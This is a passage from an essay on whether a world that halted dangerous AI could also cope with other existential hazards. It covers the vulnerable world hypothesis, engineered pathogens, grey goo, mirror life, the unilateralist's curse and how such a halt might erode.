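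If the research restrictions failed, AI would become a Type-1 danger, and the halt would require policing individuals, which chip inspectors cannot do. Officials who maintained a halt for decades might therefore have learned something about watching individuals, but only those able to do advanced AI research. Scher and colleagues think there are probably thousands or tens of thousands of such people, and far more people have some training in biology.

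### One person with common materials

Suppose a world that has halted AI discovers easy nukes, and every government sincerely agrees within a day that nobody may build one. The agreement alone would not stop the people who want to use the bomb, because they are not party to it. The chip registers and export controls would be useless, since the materials are already in every home.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from trying to destroy a city. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would be destroyed. At five million deaths per city, 40 million people would die. That would be horrifying, but well below his threshold for devastation.

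The same police force would not be enough against a germ that could kill billions after one release. Even if the police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt, their chance of stopping all 8,000 would be 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%. Most of the 8,000 people would probably lack the skill or never try, but even 800 attempts would leave about an 8% chance that at least one succeeded.

A treaty would have some value even here. If a single country did not police its citizens, someone there could destroy everyone else, and the sanctions and inspections created for AI could help force that country to act. This is why Bostrom thinks a germ of this kind calls for both strong policing and strong global governance.

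Bostrom does not think every dangerous technology requires constant surveillance of everyone, which would bring its own dangers. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says critics often misread him on this, and notes that he was discussing a particular kind of biological black ball. The misreading is partly understandable, because Bostrom also argues that a *general* ability to survive whatever technology is invented would require both kinds of control.

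An AI halt would therefore do little against a technology that needs nothing scarce. Fortunately, many dangerous technologies need something scarce, which can be a single ingredient. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude nuclear bomb would be alarmingly simple for anyone who already had the plutonium. Energy is no obstacle either. Nielsen calculates that, at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. On this account, nuclear weapons are close to being a Type-1 technology, and the difficulty of getting plutonium keeps them in the hands of states.

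When a technology needs no scarce ingredient, governments can sometimes make one scarce. Bostrom suggests that instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could restrict synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Inspectors would then have only a few sites to visit, as with chip factories. The carry-over argument looks quite good here, because officials who had tracked chips from the factory to the data centre would know how to run such a system. But they would have to start before the machines became common. Controls on equipment also do not stop knowledge from spreading, which Bostrom says is increasingly the main concern in biosecurity.

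Atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology, might offer even less to control. Its machines would build objects with every atom in its intended place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that an advanced form could in principle use cheap raw materials. Inspectors would then have to control the machines or their designs instead of the materials.

Governments might also have only days or hours to respond to a dangerous discovery, whereas international agreements often take decades. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory that publishes a paper, and a blogger who works out a week later how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. A world that had halted unfriendly AI would at least have a standing body that could change a rule quickly, but the new rule would help only if the police were already able to enforce it.

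### Whether destruction is becoming easier

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson questions whether Type-1 dangers are growing. People in the technology industry often say that guns, germs, computer hacking and so on allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

He quotes two people who had looked for one. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. In 2018 the researcher Anders Sandberg used an index of how deadly weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally deadly, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that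 small groups could do.

Kelly's claim is hard to check, but it is less absurd than it sounds. In 2015 a pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into the Alps, and in 2003 an arsonist with petrol killed 192 on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea. Fire is a very old weapon, but both killers relied on modern transport to bring their victims together.

Cost per death is a poor guide to the danger of theft because, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, thieves do not pay what it cost to build a weapon. Deaths also do not show exactly how much damage people are able to do. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* makes a similar point in reply to Tabarrok, who took comfort from the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. The balance between attack and defence is specific to a pair of opponents, usually two states contesting some territory, so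 a worldwide count of deaths does not measure it.

There is better evidence that the tools are spreading. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that precision manufacturing, powerful simulations and specialised nuclear engineering are increasingly available outside the advanced nuclear states, and that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs. This is a reason to expect a trend that Hanson could not find in the past. But the argument mostly concerns governments with secret programmes, and a lone bomb-maker would still have no plutonium.

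The lack of a trend is also weak evidence against black balls, because a single discovery could suddenly make destruction much easier. Nobody could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of explosives drawn in 1940. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and told his colleagues, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, Hanson has shown that people who say destruction is *already* becoming easier for individuals need better evidence than they usually give.

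*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises two other objections, that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first offers little reassurance because a Type-1 vulnerability might require only one such person, and the other types require none. Halting unfriendly AI would give the second some support by showing that humanity can decline to develop a technology, but work in biology and physics would continue. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic, and that it would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

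Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because it is very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent against those it would cause. He thinks Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance without looking for new harms. The criticism is fair, since Bostrom says almost nothing about the harms in his paper. Bostrom's defence is that he offers only one consideration among many, with a weight roughly proportional to the chance that his hypothesis is true.

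A world that has halted AI would be least protected against individuals using common materials, but if Hanson's doubts are right, that weakness might never matter.

### Testing and refining the hypothesis

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the default condition. He sees the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He implicitly believed the friendly hypothesis for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume it without giving a reason.

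Neither hypothesis is easy to test, because both concern every technology that humanity might ever invent. Inventing something cheap that killed everyone would refute the friendly version, but Nielsen adds that even this would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypotheses are as they learn more. He also thinks fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons should make them cautious, since each would have been hard to predict.

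One argument for the friendly world is that if there were an easy way to destroy everything, it would have been found by chance already. Nielsen partly accepts this, but he notes that billions of years of random motion have tried only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, for instance. Someone who understood water deeply could go straight to a dangerous arrangement, though he doesn't suggest that one is likely to exist.

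Nielsen imagines a planet that is vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once somebody worked out the chemistry, a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world can go a long time without disaster and still be in great danger, but it provides no evidence that Earth has anything like magnesium sand.

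He also refines the hypothesis by arguing that a technology's danger depends on the conditions around it. Fire is a much smaller threat in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it. A technology's type in the table can therefore change. A germ that would need intense policing today might need very little if everyone had a vaccine, and Bostrom similarly says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. A world that had halted unfriendly AI would have some control over this, since it could pay for defences while it still had time.

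In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for changing both the urn and the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies help create the residual's members, so resisting totalitarianism would make it smaller. That seems worth doing anyway, but by Bostrom's reasoning even halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk only modestly.

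Ćirković objects that inventors do not draw from the urn at random. Each technology grows out of others, so he proposes that researchers map the possibilities in advance, identify the black balls and leave them undrawn. He compares this to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who cannot describe every part of a car but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. He replies to those who think the task impossible that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. The example also weakens his own case, because it shows a leading expert failing to foresee the future of his own invention.

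Even a partial map would be useful against Type-0 accidents, which agreement and policing do little to prevent. The technical body that had set the limits on AI would be a natural choice to draw it up. But it would have to be careful about who saw the map, since Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by spreading dangerous information. On Nielsen's planet, for example, a chemist who published a full warning about the sand would also reveal how to ignite it.

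## Hazards that could defeat a well-coordinated civilisation

On Nielsen's imaginary planet, the sand could catch fire even if every government kept all its treaties. The undefeated-hazard argument is that humanity faces some comparable danger. It has a strong form and a weaker one, which need very different evidence.

The strong form of the claim is that some hazard would destroy humanity however well people coordinated. To establish this, someone would have to show that the technology is possible, that no defence against it would work, and that a civilisation determined to avoid it would end up with it anyway. The last is the hardest to show, because people can usually avoid a technology by not doing the research.

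Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) comes close to the strong form. He uses "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. A recipe is "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technology people had. His example, which he finds implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it. Suppressing research is a form of coordination, so coordination could stop even this hazard unless somebody found the recipe before anyone knew to stop looking.

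The weaker form of the claim is that real governments would probably miss the hazard even with the best coordination they could achieve. Evidence for this is easier to collect, such as how many people could build the weapon and how often inspectors have overlooked similar ones. The Soviet germ-weapons programme supports it, because Western governments failed to recognise the programme's size for years.

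Nielsen thinks recipes for ruin will probably be found eventually if discovery continues under existing institutions. He admits relying partly on intuition, which he suspects physicists and chemists share more often than economists because they have a better sense of how much power is hidden in matter. Hanson, the economist who doubts that such technologies are likely, is an exception because he studied physics first. Nielsen also says that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would likely leave the whole concern to future generations. So although he is one of the more worried writers on this subject, he might be fairly relaxed about a world that had halted AI, at least for a while.

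Five properties make a hazard difficult for a well-coordinated civilisation:

- Nobody knows about the danger until it strikes.
- One failure is enough to cause the catastrophe.
- The means are cheap and easy to hide.
- Nobody can withdraw the knowledge once it is out.
- Defence is much harder than attack.

A hazard with only one or two of these properties may be manageable. Nuclear missiles are very hard to defend against, and knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons has spread widely, but humanity has survived eighty years with them, partly because plutonium is difficult to make and hide.

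### Mistakes that everyone shares

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion would then fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

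In a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Teller and two colleagues argued that a runaway reaction in the atmosphere was unlikely. They recommended further work because the reasoning was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The United States had already exploded several bombs by then.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Hans Bethe rejected any such probability because he considered igniting the atmosphere impossible.

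The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but American weapon designers badly underestimated the yield of the hydrogen bomb they detonated in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel, about 40% of the lithium, and assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 as well, producing tritium that fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died.

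Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* that the physicists got one major thermonuclear calculation right and another wrong. He argues that this record was too unreliable to risk humanity's future on, though it does not mean that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of igniting.

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, had already examined how such errors affect very small probabilities. The overall risk is an average of the risk if the calculation is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a safety report gives the chance of disaster as one in a billion. If one such report in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1%, the total is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

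Physicists have better evidence about the safety of particle accelerators. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce, have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, so similar collisions have already happened many times without destroying either. There is no comparable evidence about a type of organism that has never existed.

Coordination would help a little even with these mistakes. The wartime physicists hurried because they feared a German bomb, whereas a world without rivals could have spent ten years studying Teller's question. But more time helps only if somebody has asked the question, and nobody at Bikini had asked about lithium-7.

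### The unilateralist's curse

A single government made each of those decisions. The danger is greater when many groups can each decide separately. Each of Ladish's ten well-meaning laboratories had a 10% chance of misjudging a disastrous experiment, so the chance that at least one went ahead was about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it would be 88%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the further off its estimate is likely to be.

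A central authority removes the curse by making only one decision count. If the authority is no wiser than a single laboratory, the chance of disaster falls from 65% to 10%. If it asks all ten laboratories and goes ahead only when at least six approve, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. This works only if the authority can stop laboratories from going ahead on their own.

The figure of 1 in 7,000 also depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty measurement, as the bomb designers did with lithium-7, they will all be wrong and the chance of disaster returns to 10%. A central authority reduces the risk from independent errors but not from a shared one.

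Voting rules also affect the risk. The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would decide by consensus. If a new line of research were legal until the council's two members agreed to ban it, either member could keep dangerous research legal by wrongly believing it safe. This would be the unilateralist's curse on a smaller scale, with a 19% chance that at least one member makes that mistake, assuming the same error rate. If the research were banned until both members approved it, both would have to make the mistake for it to go ahead. That rule would also delay some harmless and useful research, but for an existential hazard that is usually better than allowing dangerous research.

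Laboratories can partly protect themselves without any authority. If only one of the ten thinks an experiment is safe, it can treat the other nine's doubts as evidence that it has missed something. But it has to know what the others think, which is difficult if they work in secret.

### Cheap and hidden means

Engineered pathogens worry biosecurity experts more than most other weapons because a small laboratory might make them unnoticed, and an authority can overrule only the people it knows about. In an essay on why experts disagree about superintelligence, Nielsen argues that some natural viruses already spread very fast, some kill most of those they infect, and some spread before symptoms appear. Nobody knows whether one virus could combine all these traits, but he thinks there is a considerable chance. He also mentions a mousepox virus that researchers accidentally made lethal even to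 vaccinated mice.

People usually cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that somebody would want to release such a thing. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. But Aum's attacks killed dozens, and its attempts to use germs failed. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and hurt nobody, apparently because they had used a harmless vaccine strain. The strongest version of this worry therefore requires an individual to do in secret what a rich organisation with its own scientists could not, though Aum was limited to the biology of thirty years ago.

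Aum's failure also bears on whether anyone can withdraw dangerous knowledge. Bostrom writes that humanity "can invent but we cannot un-invent", and the early history of the atomic bomb supports him. Spies helped the Soviet Union to build one by 1949, but he says it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In a 1995 paper on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued instead that making a bomb depends on practical skill that people pass on by working together, and that this skill would fade if designers stopped for a generation. A milder loss of skill occurred in the United States, where engineers in the 2000s needed years to relearn how to make a classified material for an old warhead. A coordinated civilisation might therefore be able to let some dangerous skills die out. However, a published genome does not fade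 as skills do, and biologists are trying to make their methods need less skill.

A new virus could spread worldwide before a vaccine is ready. If 1,000 infections doubled every four days unchecked, they would reach the whole world population after 23 doublings, or about three months. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Until a vaccine is ready, people can stay apart, filter the air and wear good masks, and a well-coordinated world could stockpile the equipment and practise these measures.

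It is also hard for a virus to kill everybody. Australian scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of infected rabbits. The rabbit population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million in two years. Milder strains then became more common because the rabbits carrying them lived longer and infected more of the others. The rabbits also became more resistant, as survivors passed on their resistance to their young. A virus that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people. Whether they could rebuild is uncertain, and somebody could release several viruses at once. Still, an engineered pandemic looks much more like a hazard that governments could stop, but might not, than one they would be unable to stop.

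Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that police forces, controls on equipment and checks on DNA orders could together prevent such an attack. Societies have usually allowed an invention and then dealt with its problems as they appeared. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term but to fail when capabilities jump suddenly, as he fears they would with superintelligence. A halt would remove that cause, leaving ordinary biological research as the main source of surprises.

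### Self-replicating machines

The engineer Eric Drexler raised the possibility of runaway machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be over 68 billion of them after ten hours. If they could feed on ordinary matter, they might consume all living things, a scenario known as "grey goo". It would have nearly all of the five properties: one escaped machine might be enough to start it, the machines would be invisible, and a defence would have to spread as fast as the goo.

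Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that any arm able to hold single atoms would be made of atoms too, so there would be no room for all the arms needed to control a reaction, and the atoms would stick to the arms. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such arms, and that cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that the machines in cells work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things. Neither persuaded the other. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. Nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose one since.

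Researchers also disagree about how bad grey goo would be. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that machines consuming the biosphere would give off a great deal of heat. If they spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish, and satellites could detect anything faster. A civilisation watching for them might have time to respond. Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that useful molecular factories would not need to replicate in the wild, so someone would have to make grey goo deliberately, and would find it difficult.

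Nielsen still finds it plausible that someone could easily create a form of grey goo that would be very hard to defend against. He argues that something like it has already happened at least twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The second took many millions of years, so it is weak evidence about how fast grey goo could spread. But his examples show that self-replicating molecular machines are possible, because every bacterium is one. Other organisms keep most bacteria from overrunning the world by eating them, infecting them or competing with them for food. A bacterium that escaped these limits would be a more credible danger than Drexler's machines.

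### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, and life on Earth mostly uses one version of each. Of the 20 standard amino acids in proteins, 19 are chiral, and those 19 all have the same handedness. In theory, a bacterium built entirely from the opposite versions would work like an ordinary one.

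Viruses that attack bacteria would also be unable to lock on to a mirror bacterium, because its molecules would have the wrong shape. The microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The immune system could have similar trouble. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the immunologist Timothy Hand was unconcerned at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realised that the cells that detect an infection and trigger the immune response use chiral sensors, so the body might never begin to respond.

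A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because much of the food in the environment has the wrong handedness for it. But many microbes can live on nutrients that are not chiral, such as carbon dioxide. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, adds that biologists could engineer mirror bacteria to use some natural chiral nutrients.

In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for America's National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, and the foundation awarded $4 million for work towards them to recipients including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended the meeting, recalls that no immunologists or infectious-disease specialists were there.

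In the same year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including this one. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping he would find a mistake, and Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope. By 2024 they had assembled a group to try to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The group failed, and Adamala and Glass changed their minds.

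Thirty-eight scientists published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They had considered defences such as mirror-image viruses, but Glass told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that none of them could think of one good enough to save the biosphere.

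#### How strong the case is

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Biologists would first have to build an ordinary living cell from non-living parts, which they cannot do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the technical report estimated that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Ireland estimates 10 to 30 years on current trends.

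Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, supports caution but thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects mirror bacteria to compete badly and puts them at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics point out that certain sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms and the immune system can recognise both.

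The glycan objection is the most useful of these, because experiments can test it. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Researchers could investigate immune escape by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building anything alive. Ellington's objection is harder to settle in advance, since the only full test of how a mirror bacterium competes in the wild is to release one. Esvelt says that nobody has meaningfully challenged the central hypothesis. Given how many specialists have tried to refute it, the danger seems real enough to justify not building the organism, though the argument for that danger is still a prediction about something that does not exist.

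#### What people have done about it

By late 2026 scientists and funders had agreed on considerable voluntary restraint. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, had refused to pay for research leading to a mirror organism. Participants at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

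Governments had done much less. Ireland found no moratorium in place in February 2026. In October, *The Economist* was still urging every capable state to ban the work and refuse to fund it. The article, which Interia translated into Polish as *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"* (2026), also called for suppliers to report orders for mirror-image molecules and for AI companies to stop public models from helping with the work. No binding international ban appears to have followed by December.

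Sources disagree about whether anyone still wants to make a mirror organism. A Think Global Health article says its writers knew of no scientist with that long-term goal, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says some laboratories have stated it. Some of those statements may be old, but the disagreement shows how little anyone checks who still has this goal.

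Kalra and colleagues think prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. There would be few reliable warning signs. A technical body that could change a rule in days is one of the more promising things an AI halt could produce, but it would be of little use here if it waited for the first success before acting.

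Restraint in mirror-life research has a good chance of working for now because a malicious group could not make mirror life alone. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that such a group would need legitimate laboratories to do most of the research first. If those laboratories stop early enough, nobody else will be able to finish it, though they may also have to give up some useful work.

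Scientists already disagree about how much research to give up. Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes, the machines that would make mirror proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them because they might make drugs that last longer in the body, and he sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Almost nobody would lose anything by agreeing not to build the organism, but some scientists and companies would lose a good deal under a ban on mirror ribosomes.

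#### Coordination without an AI precedent

The response to mirror life is some evidence that people can coordinate against a new existential hazard without first halting AI. Scientists noticed the danger at least a decade ahead, tried to prove themselves wrong, and gave up their own projects. Ladish said nobody hears about cases like this, in which people prevent a dangerous technology before it exists.

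Mirror life was also an unusually easy case. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners an obvious advantage. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have little use. AI is much harder to give up, so success with mirror life is weak evidence that governments could halt AI. Most of the early work on stopping mirror life also happened without an AI halt, so little of any eventual success could be credited to carry-over from one.

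The early work depended on people who already worried about other existential risks. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to found, has also been a major funder of research on the dangers of AI. Concern moved from one hazard to another in this case, much as the premise about leaders implies, but these people did not have to stop unfriendly AI before others would listen to them.

A halt would help more with the next stage. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China on shared risk assessments, early norms and eventually monitoring. They also want it to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. Two governments that already inspected each other's data centres would find these measures easier to arrange. They could also extend them to mirror ribosomes, where voluntary restraint is weakest.

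### Surviving one hazard after another

Even a civilisation that is very good at handling hazards may not survive if it faces many of them. Suppose it has a 95% chance of handling each one, each failure is fatal, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of surviving ten hazards is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it has a 99% chance of handling each one, its chance of surviving all ten rises to about 90%.

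| Chance of handling each hazard | 5 hazards | 10 hazards | 20 hazards | 50 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

On these assumptions, a civilisation can be well coordinated by any ordinary standard and still probably die, even if no single hazard is unstoppable. This possibility is perhaps the best argument for the weaker form, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is unlikely to hold.

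The same government would face all ten hazards, with the same strengths and weaknesses. In the extreme case, 95% of civilisations could handle every hazard and the other 5% could handle none. A civilisation would still have a 95% chance of handling each hazard, but its chance of surviving all ten would also be 95%, because any civilisation that could handle one could handle the rest. The true chance is presumably between this and the roughly 60% that would follow if the outcomes were independent. Having halted AI would be some evidence that a civilisation was one of the capable ones.

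Learning could help as well. If the chance of failure began at 5% and halved after each success, the chance of surviving all ten hazards would be about 90%, the same as for a civilisation with a constant 99% chance of surviving each one. The carry-over argument is in effect a claim that something like this would happen. But surviving one hazard could also leave civilisation less able to handle the next. If the third left it badly damaged, and its chance of handling each later one fell from 95% to 80%, its chance of surviving all ten would be only about 18%.

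The hazards would not be equally difficult. Suppose a civilisation has a 99% chance of handling each of nine hazards, but only a 50% chance with a tenth that is cheap, hidden and impossible to defend against. Its chance of handling all ten is then about 46%. Even if it were certain to handle the other nine, that would rise only to 50%, so most of the remaining danger would come from the hazard its methods suited least.

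## Whether the coordination would last, and the dangers it brings

To survive ten hazards in a row, a civilisation would have to stay well coordinated through all of them, and the last might arrive long after people had stopped worrying about AI. The carry-over argument assumes that a civilisation could stay coordinated that long, but the coordination might end once the emergency had passed. Lasting coordination could also be dangerous if governments kept the powers they had taken to stop AI and used them badly.

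### How a halt could decay

Cheating on a halt would tend to get cheaper over time. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who argued in 2023 against pausing AI indefinitely, notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He also cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given result halves about every nine months. Governments could make chips more expensive, but he thinks ordinary hardware progress might cancel even a 1,000% increase in production costs within a decade.

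A rough calculation shows how long a halt might remain enforceable. Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $1 billion when the halt begins, and that inspectors lose control once it costs $1 million, because thousands of groups could then afford it. The cost would have to halve about ten times. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years and better methods halved the computation needed every nine months, the cost would fall that far in about six years. If restrictions slowed both kinds of progress by 90%, it would take nearly sixty.

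Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". On the assumptions above, governments would have to slow progress by about 93% to get eighty years. That may be possible. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the research group AI Impacts expects AI methods to improve far more slowly during a long halt, because money and talent would move to other industries.

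A halt would also have to survive changes of government. In 2015 the United States and other powers reached a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear programme. President Trump pulled out in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

A halt can also break down when rivals fall out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the next month it set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground, and that treaty is still in force. So governments can repair a broken halt, but a two-year lapse in a halt on superintelligence might give somebody enough time to build it.

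Yudkowsky and Soares think governments would uphold a halt for their own survival. A leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. They concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Barnett thinks that without a world government, governments would probably give in to the temptation. He points out that they have tried for years to get rid of tax havens and have failed because each haven profits from staying out of the agreement. A country that built advanced AI could gain far more than a tax haven does.

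The disagreement is mostly about what leaders would believe. Just after a frightening accident, most of them might well regard building superintelligence as suicide. Their successors forty years later would not remember the accident, and might pay more attention to the 95%.

AI Impacts argues that an institution lasts only if each new generation comes to believe in it. If each generation has a 90% chance of renewing the halt, the halt has an 81% chance of lasting two generations (about 50 years) but only a 1.5% chance of lasting forty (about 1,000 years). With a 99% chance per generation, those figures rise to 98% and 67%. AI Impacts says most of the historical evidence concerns worldwide pauses of about 50 years, so we can learn little from it about the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want.

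Kevin Kelly, who doubted that individuals have become deadlier, is pessimistic about bans in general. In *The Futility of Prohibition* he lists inventions that authorities have restricted or banned on a wide scale, from crossbows to vaccines, and concludes that it is very hard to say no to a technology. AI Impacts replies with examples of things that people could probably have developed but didn't, such as cloned soldiers and nuclear explosives for construction work. Most of Kelly's examples already existed and had plenty of buyers. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to stop an invention from appearing than to stop it from spreading, because only a few places are good at inventing things and many more can copy them. That is more encouraging for a halt on superintelligence or mirror life than for one on ordinary genetic engineering, which laboratories all over the world already use.

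If the halt collapsed, the agreements that had grown out of it might collapse too. Russia suspended New START largely in protest at Western support for Ukraine, which had little to do with counting warheads. If a single council ran both the chip inspections and a later system for biology, a dispute over chips could stop both. Separate bodies would take longer to set up, but one could survive the failure of the other.

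### Ways out of a halt

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No", because researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or some rogue group would get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people’s thoughts and activities". They would oppose it even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

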